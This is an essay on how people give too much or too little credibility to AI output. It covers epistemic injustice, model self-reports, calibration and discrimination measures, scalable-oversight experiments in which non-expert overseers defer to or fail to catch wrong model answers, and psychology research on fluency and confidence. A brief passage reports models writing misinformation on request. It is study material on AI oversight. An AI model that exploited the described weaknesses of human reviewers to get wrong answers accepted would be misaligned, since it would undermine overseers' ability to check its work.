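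Suppose the doctor would otherwise have thought an earlier dose was as likely as not. On questions like this, the nurse is right 90% of the time and the summaries are right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The nurse's report multiplies the odds of an earlier dose by 9 (0.9/0.1), and the summary divides them by 4 (0.8/0.2). The odds are then 9 to 4, so the evidence supports about 69% confidence in what the nurse said.

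In one version of the case, the doctor correctly takes the nurse to be right 90% of the time. But he treats the summary as 95% reliable because it is polished, which makes the odds 9 to 19 that the nurse's report is right. His confidence in her report falls to 32%, and he orders a second dose.

In another version, he judges the summary correctly but is prejudiced against the nurse because of her accent and believes she is right only 70% of the time. The odds are now 7 to 12, so his confidence in her report is 37%, and he again orders the dose. If he makes both mistakes, his confidence falls to 11%. The patient suffers the same harm each time, but telling the doctor how often the summaries are wrong would correct him only if he had overrated them.

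When the doctor is prejudiced, the nurse suffers testimonial injustice in Fricker's sense. When he only overrates the AI's summary, it is less clear what she can complain of. He has no prejudice against her, but he still believes her report less than the evidence supports, because the summary contradicts it. The case resembles Lackey's peer-excess, in which a hearer overrates a speaker's colleagues, except that the software is not the nurse's peer, so she has no claim to equal standing with it.

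Lackey's remark that with computers it is enough to match belief to the evidence concerns what people owe to computers, not what the doctor owes the nurse. She may well be right that the doctor would not wrong the summary by believing it too little. But he believes it more than the evidence supports, so he fails to meet even her standard for computers, and the nurse's report loses influence as a result.

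If a faulty monitor had misled the doctor instead, most people would probably call him mistaken, or careless with the patient, but not unjust to the nurse. The same judgment seems right for a single misleading summary. It is less convincing if the hospital knows that its summaries miss late entries and still tells doctors to prefer them to what nurses report. Nurses might then stop reporting what they see. Kay and colleagues discuss a similar effect among people used to being disbelieved, which the philosopher Kristie Dotson calls testimonial smothering. The nurses' complaint would then be against the hospital's managers, who chose to disregard what their staff knew.

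An accurate estimate of the nurse's reliability does not prove that the doctor has treated her justly, either. Luzzi (2023), in *Testimonial Injustice from Countervailing Prejudices*, argues that a hearer can commit testimonial injustice even when two prejudices cancel out and the speaker receives the credibility she is due. A doctor might look down on nurses but overrate this one because of her social class, and arrive at the correct figure of 90% by luck.

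However, a person's correct view can be outweighed even when nobody has misjudged the evidence. If the summaries really were right 95% of the time, the doctor's 32% would fit his evidence, although he would be wrong about the dose.

### Algorithmic epistemic injustice

The first version of the nurse's case is an example of what Bao calls "automation-induced testimonial injustice", in which the confident and fluent output of language models lowers the credibility that people give to competing human testimony. Bao thinks this happens systematically. Testing that empirical claim would require experiments in which a person and a model contradict each other. Calling the effect an injustice also needs a separate defence when the hearer has no prejudice. Bao's idea of an "algorithmic Gettier case", in which a model's output is true by accident, fits the argument about excess better, because an overseer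 can place too much confidence even in a true claim.

Byrnes and Spear named the wider field algorithmic epistemic injustice in 2023, according to Kay and colleagues. Much of the early work concerned systems that classify people. Symons and Alvarado examined the case of a prisoner who was refused parole after COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, assessed him. He gave the people in charge evidence for his case, but they continued to detain him. Pozzi examined how scores for the risk of opioid misuse can serve as markers of a patient's trustworthiness. A doctor who accepts such a score may then doubt what the patient says about her pain.

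Here the software's claim is about the person whose word it outweighs, so that person has a stronger complaint than the nurse. Some philosophers think the claim alone can wrong someone. *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* (Ma and Valton, 2023) discusses Brisha Borden, a black woman with four juvenile misdemeanours, whom COMPAS gave a risk score of 8. Vernon Prater, a white man who had committed two armed robberies and attempted a third, got a 3. One author thinks the score itself wronged Borden, but the other does not find this intuitive if nobody learned of the score or acted on it. Credibility excess arises only when someone, such as a judge, believes the score.

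Kay and colleagues extend the field to systems that generate text and images. They describe two forms of testimonial injustice: models repeat prejudices from their training data, and people deliberately use models to discredit others. In two other forms of injustice, models misrepresent experiences they have no adequate concepts for, or serve speakers of some languages worse than speakers of others. They write that testimonial injustice through an algorithm "requires a credibility excess", because people believe the algorithm's account over the person's. This is right about which account people believe when the two conflict, but wrong if it means that people must overrate the algorithm as a source, because the prejudiced doctor judges the summary correctly and still believes it over the nurse.

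One of Kay and colleagues' main examples is a set of tests that the company NewsGuard ran in early 2023. GPT-3.5 produced false narratives for 80 of 100 prompts, and GPT-4 produced them for all 100. The narratives included the lie that bereaved parents of the Parkland school shooting were hired actors. Kay and colleagues acknowledge that the tests simulated misinformation. The tests show what those models would write on request, but not whether any reader believed it, so they are not evidence of credibility excess.

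A model may also displace the word of someone who is absent. In *Zero-click AI epistemic injustice and the governance of digital knowledge infrastructures*, Öztürkcan (2026) studies platforms that answer questions directly without prominently showing their sources. The original writers lose visibility and credit, even when the answer is accurate and readers believe it exactly as much as they should. Correcting readers' confidence would not resolve this complaint, which is about authorship.

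### Reports about inner states

People may also believe models too little, and Petruzella thinks they do so when a model's output concerns its own inner states. A user who believes a chatbot about the date of the Battle of Hastings will often dismiss the sentence "I find this problem interesting" without considering whether it could be true. Petruzella compares this with testimonial injustice because people dismiss the sentence based on the kind of thing that produced it, before looking at any evidence. The comparison leaves out social identity, oppression and harm to the speaker, and Petruzella does not claim that anyone is wronging AI systems. Petruzella asks that people evaluate such statements fairly, which might still lead them to disbelieve the statements.

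Petruzella's best example is a double standard about training. When a model denies having feelings, people tend to accept the denial, but when it claims to have them, they say it was trained to talk that way. Training shapes both answers. Petruzella calls the resulting problem the credibility trap. Whether developers train a model to deny consciousness, claim it or express uncertainty, the resulting statement is suspect.

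The obvious objection is that the two subjects differ. Historians examined evidence about Hastings, and their writing became training data. Text about feelings describes human feelings, so it can teach a model the vocabulary without giving it any knowledge of itself. Petruzella replies that human reports of pain also lack this kind of outside evidence, and people accept them because they assume the speaker has access to her own mind. But whether a model has that access is in dispute. Biological similarity gives people a reason to assume it of one another, and they have no comparable reason to assume it of software. Petruzella makes a stronger argument in asking sceptics to say what evidence would change their minds, such as internal structures that reliably match a model's reports.

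Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced where AI systems' statements about their own consciousness come from. The standard denial of consciousness was almost absent from the large body of text that models first learn from, but common in the small set of example dialogues used later. Those dialogues make models speak in the first person as an AI by default, and training on preferences then suppresses claims to be conscious. Šekrst argues that whether such a statement is evidence depends on reference and causation, which roughly means that the

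 statement has to be about the system's own states and those states have to help produce it.

These findings give people a reason other than prejudice against machines to doubt a model's claim to have feelings, so their doubt need not be a credibility deficit. The findings also support Petruzella's point about the double standard, because a denial with this history is poor evidence that a model has no feelings. Someone who treats the denial as conclusive gives it too much credibility.

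Petruzella notes that people already take some self-reports seriously, such as a system's statement that it cannot see current information. A coding agent's statement that it has read every file is a similarly practical report and, unlike a claim about feelings, an overseer can check it against the log.

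## Telling excess credibility from justified trust

An overseer's credibility excess on a claim is the difference

E = c − r

where c is her degree of belief in the claim and r is the degree that her evidence supports. For the lawyer who was 95% confident when her evidence supported 80%, E was 0.15. If E is negative, she has given the claim a credibility deficit. If it is zero, her trust is justified, even if the claim turns out to be false.

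Researchers can ask an overseer for c, but nobody can observe r directly. They usually estimate r from a track record, by collecting many answers and comparing the share that were right with how strongly people believed them. This works if the overseer knows nothing about an answer beyond the system's general record. It works less well if she has good but misleading evidence, as the jurors in the shaken-baby trial may have had.

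### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a system is right on 90% of questions, and an overseer cannot distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. She gives each answer 90% belief. In every hundred answers she will strongly believe about ten false ones, but E is zero for each, because she had the same evidence about those ten as about the rest. Believing one of them therefore does not show that she is gullible.

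Her judgements are well calibrated, because her stated confidence matches the share of them that prove right. But they have no discrimination, meaning they don't separate correct outputs from wrong ones, so she is useless as a filter.

An overseer's average confidence can also match the average accuracy of the answers while she trusts some of them too much. Suppose she is 98% confident in well-written answers and 82% confident in clumsy ones. If half the answers are of each kind and both kinds are right 90% of the time, her average confidence is 90%, but she has an excess of 0.08 on the well-written answers and a deficit of 0.08 on the clumsy ones. Researchers would miss this unless they compared confidence with accuracy separately for each kind.

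### The cost of each kind of error

An overseer often has to accept or reject an answer, however strongly she believes it. Her false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs that she accepts, and her false rejection rate is the share of correct outputs that she rejects.

Two overseers review the same 100 answers, 90 of which are right. Overseer A accepts them all. Overseer B accepts 80 of the 90 right answers and rejects 6 of the 10 wrong ones. B makes fewer correct judgments than A, 86 against 90, but may still do less harm, because the two kinds of error are rarely equally serious. If the answers are changes to a hospital's software, a false acceptance might put a fault into use, while a false rejection might only mean that a second person has to look. In this example, a false acceptance does 20 units of harm and a false rejection does 1. The table adds an overseer C, who rejects everything.

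| Overseer | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Correct judgements | Cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 10 (100%) | 0 of 90 (0%) | 90 | 200 |
| B | 4 of 10 (40%) | 10 of 90 (11%) | 86 | 90 |
| C | 0 of 10 (0%) | 90 of 90 (100%) | 10 | 90 |

B does better than A when a false acceptance is more than about 1.7 times as bad as a false rejection. When it is 20 times as bad, she does no better than C, who didn't need to read anything. Her judgement is useful only between those two ratios.

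If A was 90% confident in each answer, her confidence matched the evidence and she had no credibility excess. Her mistake was then to act on that confidence, because with these stakes she should accept an answer only if the chance that it is right is above 20/21, or about 95%. She needs a stricter rule for accepting answers, or a way to tell right answers from wrong ones, rather than lower confidence.

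B has such a way, and it gives her evidence that A lacks. Of the 84 answers B accepts, 80 are right, so if she knows her own record, she can be about 95% confident in those answers and about 63% confident in the 16 she rejects. An overseer who is better at telling right answers from wrong ones can therefore believe some answers more strongly without giving them excess credibility.

Accepting everything, as A does, takes no skill, so it is a natural benchmark for oversight. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner, Huang et al., 2025) similarly uses standard classification measures to compare people who have AI advice with people alone and with AI alone.

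### Bowman and colleagues and the reanalysis

One influential experiment seemed to show people easily beating that benchmark. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tested whether people could get reliable answers out of an unreliable model that knew more than they did. They used a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant from Anthropic, small and error-prone by later standards. One group of participants answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that covers subjects from school to professional level. Another group had five minutes to answer questions about a story of about 5,000 words, too long to read in that time.

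On the exam questions, participants scored 57.2% alone and 75.4% with the assistant, while the assistant alone scored 65.6% with the best of several prompting methods. On the stories, the figures were 48.6%, 76.8% and 66.9%. Each group had only five members, and the researchers left out one from each who had done far better than the others unaided. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which people overseeing new work usually can't do.

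The study sorted answers into five levels of confidence and averaged the gaps between confidence and accuracy at each level. On the exam questions, this calibration error rose from 6 to 12 points when people had the assistant. The measure doesn't distinguish excess confidence from a deficit, but comparing average confidence with accuracy suggests which occurred. Average confidence on the exam questions rose from 54% to 80%, so participants went from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident. On the stories it rose from 38%, well below their unaided accuracy, to 75%, just below their accuracy with the assistant.

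The researchers also pooled four people's answers to each question, giving more weight to confident ones. When the pooled confidence in an exam answer was 99%, the answer was right 81% of the time. Some of that gap may come from the pooling, which multiplies people's probabilities together as if each person had separate evidence, although all four had questioned the same model. These figures also measure people's confidence in their own final answers, which is related to but distinct from the credibility they gave the model.

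Bowman and colleagues thought that participants had done well partly by cross-examining the assistant, for example by resetting the conversation and asking about each option separately. But Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, obtained the transcripts and found that participants had taken fewer turns on exam questions they got right (4.5 on average) than on those they got wrong (5.6). Participants did best when they had not consulted the assistant. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern.

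Hard questions probably led to longer conversations, so this doesn't mean that questioning the assistant did harm. But it suggests a simpler explanation for the high scores, that people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the assistant on the rest. A rough calculation shows that this could account for the scores. If people who scored 57.2% on four-choice questions either knew the answer or guessed at random, they knew about 43% of the answers. The assistant also scored 57.2% when asked directly. If people answered what they knew and copied the assistant on everything else, and it did no worse on those questions than overall, they would score about 76%, close to their actual score of 75.4%.

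This strategy doesn't require spotting mistakes in the model's reasoning, and its advantage shrinks as models learn what their overseers know. The explanation doesn't fit the stories, where Recchia and colleagues found no link between turns and accuracy. Participants could not have known those answers in advance, but they could check the assistant's claims by asking for a quotation and searching the story for it.

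### Questioning a model that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on questions that few participants could answer from their own knowledge. In the first, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave a probability for each option, questioned a model for as long as they liked, and gave their probabilities again. The instructions suggested the tactics that had seemed to work for Bowman's participants. The model was a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, which had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

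Participants scored about 55% before the conversation and 71% after it. They would have scored 75% by accepting the model's original answers, and the difference was statistically significant. A possible bonus of £6 had no detectable effect.

Participants ended up right on 72 of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong, but their overall score implies that they missed about 100 of the 576 that it had got right. Their false acceptance rate was therefore about 63%, and their false rejection rate about 18%. If a false acceptance does more than about one and a half times as much harm as a false rejection, they did better than if they had always accepted the model's answer, despite their lower score. They don't deserve all the credit, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants drew out contradictions, pieced together the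 answer from several replies, or both.

The probability that a typical participant gave to the model's original answer rose from 53% to 81%, a little more than its 75% record would support. This suggests excess credibility but doesn't measure it, because the figures come from a statistical model of the log-odds, which doesn't give the same result as averaging the probabilities, and because participants also had some evidence from their conversations.

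Half the participants also read two arguments before their conversation, one for each option. *Confirmation bias* gives their source as GPT-4 in the main text but GPT-3.5 in an appendix. The arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy, which was 73% with them and 69% without. In an analysis the researchers had not planned, people who had read the arguments were more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong.

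But the same people had worse Brier scores. A Brier score measures how far stated probabilities are from the truth, and lower is better. The paper doesn't give its formula, but its numbers fit the version that adds the squared errors in the probabilities of the two options. Someone who gives the right option 80% is off by 0.2 on both options and scores 0.08. Someone who gives the wrong option 80% scores 1.28, and an even split scores 0.5. People who read the arguments averaged 0.376, compared with 0.329 for people who did not. Under this formula, giving 75% to each of the model's original answers would score 0.375.

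A Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination, so a worse score doesn't necessarily mean more excess credibility. People who had read both arguments moved less toward the model's answer. The others usually deferred with more confidence, and they scored better because the model was usually right. Recchia and colleagues warn that this result may not hold under other conditions. If the model had been wrong half the time, the more cautious group would probably have scored better.

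### Researching the model's answers

In the second experiment, people had more time and a way to check the answers. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, on surgery, translation into Lojban and the two areas of law. For each question, participants gave their probabilities, read an answer from GPT-4 (the June 2023 version) with step-by-step reasoning, and gave their probabilities again. They then searched the web for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave their final probabilities. GPT-4 had chosen which answer to defend and was right on 75% of the questions, so simply deferring to it was harder to beat than in experiments that assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time. Half the participants also received six research questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check its answer.

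People with the research questions were right 73% of the time and people without them 74%, so neither group did better than deferring to the AI would have. The difference was not significant overall. Among the first 67 people, those with the questions did slightly but significantly worse. This disadvantage did not appear among the remaining 39, who were paid $15 for each correct answer and could stop early if they were sure, but that group may have been too small to reveal it. The researchers also had ten people search the web without seeing an AI answer. They averaged 73%, but their scores ranged from 50% to 90%, and the best two beat everyone in the main experiment. Because this group was small and not randomly assigned, its results can't show that seeing the AI's answer held people back.

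Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after reading it, and more confident again after their research, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so they had some ability to tell the two apart. The 2026 conference version of *Confirmation Bias* includes participants' own explanations. One researched a medical question, found nothing that disputed the model, and concluded that "AI was correct". Another assumed that any mismatch with the research questions would expose an error, found none, and grew more confident.

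Finding no contradiction can be good evidence that an answer is right if the search was likely to expose a wrong one. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and a search would never contradict a right answer but would expose a wrong one 80% of the time. Finding nothing then raises the chance that the answer is right to about 94%. If the search would expose a wrong answer only 10% of the time, finding nothing raises it to only about 77%. These participants' searches were probably closer to the weaker search. For the answers that GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of its research questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Among the questions it had marked as high priority, the share was still only 55%.

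Even someone who weighed her findings perfectly would become more confident in some wrong answers, but for others she would find the contradiction and her confidence would fall sharply. By Bayes' rule, her average log-odds over many wrong answers should fall or stay level. The participants' average rose, which is good evidence that they gave their findings too much weight. It isn't conclusive, because there were only twelve wrong answers and the web may have been unusually misleading about those. Participants may also have believed GPT-4 too little at first and partly corrected that.

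Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs. They stress that their results apply to simple methods and non-expert judges, and have little bearing on whether better methods of oversight could work. The models date from 2023, and a stronger model's output might contain fewer contradictions for a non-expert to find.

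### A meta-analysis of people working with AI

In a much larger body of research, people with AI help also often did worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, most before chatbots were in wide use. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. The paper reports the results as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores.

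People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone (g = −0.23). Results varied greatly between experiments, and Recchia and colleagues point out that the loss was not evident when the studies from 2022 and 2023 were taken separately.

The human-AI combination did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than people at the task (g = −0.54), but it beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same design for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, while people classifying pictures of birds scored 81% alone and 90% with it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also have better discrimination,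 meaning they are better at judging when to trust the AI's answer over their own.

People who score lower than the AI they consult lose accuracy by rejecting its correct answers, not by believing it too much. Someone who accepted every one of the AI's verdicts on the hotel reviews would have scored 73%. The participants scored 69%, so they must have replaced right verdicts with wrong ones more often than the reverse. The same is true of the people who questioned GPT-3.5. Participants may also have believed the AI's wrong answers far too much, but to find out, researchers would need their stated confidence or separate error rates for the AI's right and wrong answers, not just a total score.

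Most of these experiments also gave people little chance to learn how much to trust the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers that reported them. The typical study had a single session of about 30 questions with no practice, and only 10 of the 74 showed participants the correct answers. A participant in such a study has little evidence about the AI's reliability, so r is uncertain in her case, even in principle.

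When the AI explained its answers but participants never learned the correct ones, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When participants received both explanations and correct answers, g was 0.30, though the range of uncertainty included zero. Berger and colleagues caution that this is a correlation between studies, and none of the studies gave feedback to some people and withheld it from others. In one experiment, Bowman's participants saw the correct answer after every question, but with the assistant's help they were only 0.7% more accurate in the second half of their work than in the first.

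## Why fluent language passes for accuracy

Most participants who questioned GPT-3.5 in Recchia and colleagues' study knew little about the topics, so they had to judge its answers partly by how they were written. Psychologists were studying how presentation affects belief long before chatbots existed. Their experiments suggest that people more readily accept a claim when it is easy to process, when its author sounds confident, and when the explanation is long or mentions a respected science. Some of these effects are much better supported than others.

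### Ease of reading

Psychologists use the term processing fluency for how easy something feels to take in. This differs from the fluency of a text, which is a property of its wording, but well-written text usually produces the feeling. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) asked 229 undergraduates whether 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" were true. The statements appeared on a white screen, some in blue or red, which stood out, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read. Students called the harder ones true about as often as chance would predict and the easier ones significantly more often, although a statement's colour is not evidence of whether it is true.

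The effect of colour contrast on whether people believe a statement was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations, and may not be reliable. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, ran two online studies modelled on a later colour-contrast experiment. Participants read the high-contrast statements faster but were no more inclined to believe them. When Aktepe and Heck combined their results with the published ones, the effect looked weaker than psychologists had thought.

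Repetition has a larger and steadier effect. In a 1977 experiment, Hasher and colleagues had people rate the truth of forty statements, and later of a second set of forty that included twenty from the first. People rated the repeated statements as more likely to be true. The usual explanation is that a statement is easier to process the second time, and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*. After correcting for the fact that small studies tend to report large effects, they put the effect at g = 0.37, on the same scale that Vaccaro and colleagues used for human-AI teams. They also cite experiments in which the effect persisted when people earned money for accuracy or already knew the relevant facts, so expertise may not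 fully protect an overseer from it.

Because a language model generates likely continuations of text, its phrasing resembles much that the reader has seen before. The answer itself is usually new to the reader, so simple repetition cannot explain its appeal. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, suggest that a familiar structure might create the same feeling as a familiar statement, though they knew of no research on whether familiar structure makes people more likely to believe a statement. They also describe an experiment by McGlone and Tofighbakhsh in which people thought an aphorism more likely to be true if it rhymed, as with "Birds of a feather flock together" compared with a version that used "conjointly" instead of "together".

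### Confidence as a sign of knowledge

Wake Forest University (2001) publicised experiments in which participants compared two financial advisers who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. The advisers were right about the same number of stocks, but one expressed much more confidence. Two thirds of the participants said they would rather hire the overconfident adviser, and most took his confidence as a sign that he knew more. Yet if both advisers are right about 70% of stocks, the one who says "70%" gives clients a better idea of how much to trust his estimates than the one who says "95%".

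Price and Stone (2004) attribute this kind of preference to a confidence heuristic, in which people assume that the more confident adviser is more often right and better informed. The heuristic works when confidence comes from knowledge. *The persuasive power of knowledge* (2018) tested it on pairs who stood to gain by identifying the same target, but only one of whom had good information about it. In an experiment with faces, the informed partners tended to be more confident, and their confidence made them persuasive. Deferring to a confident partner makes sense in that situation, because that partner has no reason to bluff.

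People can learn to discount confidence, but only if they find out who was right. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* describes research in which participants believed a highly confident eyewitness more than a cautious one, and began to discount misplaced confidence only with experience. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, found that people fall back on the confidence heuristic when feedback is unavailable or costly. Overseers are often in that position. A lawyer without time to check every research note, for example, may have to go by tone.

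Some people may resist the heuristic even without feedback. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers regard moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except where the situation leaves little room for doubt. Relying on this finding to choose overseers would be unwise, because one of Price and Stone's experiments suggested that people with a greater "need for cognition", roughly a taste for effortful thinking, more strongly preferred the more extreme adviser.

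### Length and irrelevant science

Weisberg and colleagues (2008) wrote a good and a circular explanation for each of 18 psychological findings, then produced a second version of each explanation with irrelevant neuroscience added. One finding was that people who know a fact tend to overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that they have trouble switching to another person's point of view. The circular one was that they make more mistakes when judging other people's knowledge, which restates the finding. The added neuroscience was that brain scans point to circuitry in the frontal lobe known to be involved in self-knowledge.

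In one study, 81 people without training, 22 students on a neuroscience course and 48 experts rated how satisfying they found good and circular explanations, with and without neuroscience. All three groups preferred the good explanations. Adding neuroscience made the circular explanations more satisfying to novices and students but not to experts, who found the good explanations less satisfying when they contained it.

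This result has replicated. In *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013) repeated the test of circular explanations five times. Across these tests and the original data, irrelevant neuroscience raised the explanations' ratings by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale. They also ran ten experiments, with nearly 2,000 people, on a similar and more famous finding that a picture of a brain makes a news article more convincing. That finding did not replicate. The picture raised agreement by only 0.07 points on a four-point scale, and the true effect could be zero.

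A later replication had more mixed results. Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, collected ratings of the frontal-lobe example from 887 German undergraduates over more than a decade. On a scale from −2 to 2, the good explanation averaged 0.83 without the neuroscience and 0.28 with it, while the circular one scored close to zero either way. In their online study of 430 people, which used all 18 findings, the neuroscience did raise ratings, mostly among people with less expertise.

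Hiring experts may not solve the problem. In the online study, expertise made people less susceptible to irrelevant science, but it didn't clearly make them better at noticing that an explanation was empty. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated good explanations 0.89 on average and circular ones 0.20, and greater expertise did not significantly widen the gap. Some people with years of academic experience in neuroscience and related fields rated a circular explanation 2 or 3.

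In *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2015), explanations that simply mentioned the brain were as satisfying as those that used neuroscience jargon, so technical vocabulary may not be what matters. Longer explanations were also more satisfying, regardless of whether they mentioned neuroscience. When participants compared two explanations directly, they generally chose the good one, but not when only the bad one mentioned neuroscience. A rater who compares two AI answers has a similar task. Perhaps people take length and scientific detail as signs of the author's effort, but participants weren't asked why they were satisfied.

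Satisfaction also differs from belief. Bennett and McLaughlin combined 60 experiments on the effect of irrelevant neuroscience and found that it was mild overall. The effect was stronger on people's satisfaction and sense of having understood than on how convincing they found the material or on mock jurors' verdicts. The 0.40 points therefore don't measure credibility excess, though they matter for a rater whose job is to say which answer she prefers.

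### What fluency is worth as evidence

Reber and Unkelbach argue that people are usually justified in treating ease of processing as a sign of truth. They assume that repetition makes a statement easier to process, whether or not it is true. The share of true statements among the easy ones is then the same as among all the statements a person has met. If most of those are true, someone who leans toward believing easy statements will be right more than half the time. For example, if 90% of easy statements are true and she accepts 60% of them regardless of their truth, she will judge 58% correctly (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4).

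This is a low standard. If 90% of statements are true, someone who accepts every one will be right 90% of the time. Reber and Unkelbach assume that false statements feel as easy to process as true ones, so ease doesn't help her tell them apart. Fluency should raise belief in an answer only if it is more common among right answers than among wrong ones.

Reber and Unkelbach give two reasons why statements that are easy to process might be more likely to be true. A question about the height of a pyramid has one true answer and countless false ones, so people probably hear the true one more often, which makes it easier to process. Coherent material is also easier to process, and an incoherent set of statements must contain at least one that is false. Human writing offers a further reason, because an author who is confused about a subject usually has trouble writing clearly about it.

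Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 60% chance that an answer is right before she considers how well it reads. All the figures in this example are invented. Human writers are fluent in 80% of their right answers and 40% of their wrong ones. If a person's answer is fluent, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it is right:

(0.80 × 0.60) / (0.80 × 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.40) = 0.48 / 0.64 = 75%

A language model is fluent in 99% of its right answers and 97% of its wrong ones. For a fluent answer from the model, the same rule gives:

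(0.99 × 0.60) / (0.99 × 0.60 + 0.97 × 0.40) = 0.594 / 0.982 ≈ 60.5%

An overseer's rule for judging people's answers was sound for the writers she learned it from. If she applies it to the model's answer, she gives that answer a 75% chance of being correct when her evidence supports 60.5%, a credibility excess of about 14.5 percentage points.

| | Human writers | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent when right | 80% | 99% |
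| Fluent when wrong | 40% | 97% |
| Chance that a fluent answer is right | 75% | 60.5% |
| Chance that a clumsy answer is right | 33% | 33% |
| Share of all answers that are clumsy | 36% | 1.8% |

A clumsy answer is equally strong evidence of error whether it comes from the model or a person, and in either case she should lower her belief that it is correct to 33%. But more than a third of the human answers are clumsy, compared with fewer than two in a hundred of the model's, so she almost never has this reason to doubt the model. Over many answers, her belief averages 60% for the human writers, which matches their accuracy, and about 74% for the model.

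The excess shrinks as a model becomes more accurate, provided she knows about the improvement. If she starts at 90% confidence, her rule for human writers raises it to 94.7%, while the evidence supports 90.2%. The excess is then only 4.5 points, though it might still matter if she has to be 95% sure before approving anything.

An overseer could learn not to treat fluency as a sign of truth. Reber and Unkelbach describe a 2007 experiment in which Unkelbach trained people on statements they could recognise as true or false, such as that a day has 24 hours. For one group, the easily legible statements were always the false ones. When these people later judged unfamiliar statements, they were less inclined to believe those that were easy to read. They also became less inclined to believe repeated statements, so they had learned to distrust the feeling of ease and not just the text's colour. But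 their training depended on knowing which statements were true, and an overseer often doesn't know which of a model's answers are true.

### The gap measured by Steyvers and colleagues

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well readers could judge a model's accuracy from its prose. They tested models from 2023 and 2024, using GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 on multiple-choice exam questions and a small version of GPT-4o on trivia. In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' answers with their ordinary explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

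The researchers compared these estimates with the models' own confidence, which readers never saw. For the exam questions, confidence was the probability a model assigned to its chosen option. For trivia, the researchers showed GPT-4o its own answer, asked whether it was true, and recorded the probability it gave to "true".

Steyvers and colleagues compared discrimination using the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 means no discrimination and 1 means perfect discrimination.

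| Model and questions | Model's own confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, exam questions | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, exam questions | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models' probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but people who read the explanations did little better than chance. On the exam questions, readers also overestimated how often the models were right.

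Some of that overconfidence may have been reasonable. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 got only 55% and 50% of the selected exam questions right. Readers who expected a more typical set would have been too confident even if they had ignored the prose. But the selection doesn't explain why readers were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, because every reader saw questions from across the range of model confidence.

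The second experiment gives better evidence that presentation itself raised belief. Another 179 people saw explanations in nine styles. For the same answer, a model might write that it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and give a long explanation, a short one or none. GPT-3.5's median long explanation had 115 words and its median short one had 34.

People believed answers more when the model said it was sure and when its explanation was longer. The extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones, as their discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a statement of confidence. The researchers varied the style without changing the answer, so only the content of the explanation could have given readers better evidence, and the scores suggest that it did not. The added belief was therefore mostly unsupported, though it made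 readers too trusting only if they had not been too sceptical to begin with.

Readers also acted on what they read. On the exam questions, they chose their own answer after seeing the model's, and agreed with it 82% of the time. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. They had little knowledge of their own with which to question a persuasive paragraph.

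These participants had no stake in any particular answer, but ordinary users often do. *Talking to Ourselves Through a Smart Mirror* (2026), a review article, argues that people approach chatbots with a conclusion in mind, ask leading questions, and stop once they get a fluent answer. If so, fluency does harm partly by ending their search early. The article calls the resulting certainty "artificial confidence" because the exchange sustains it without adding evidence.

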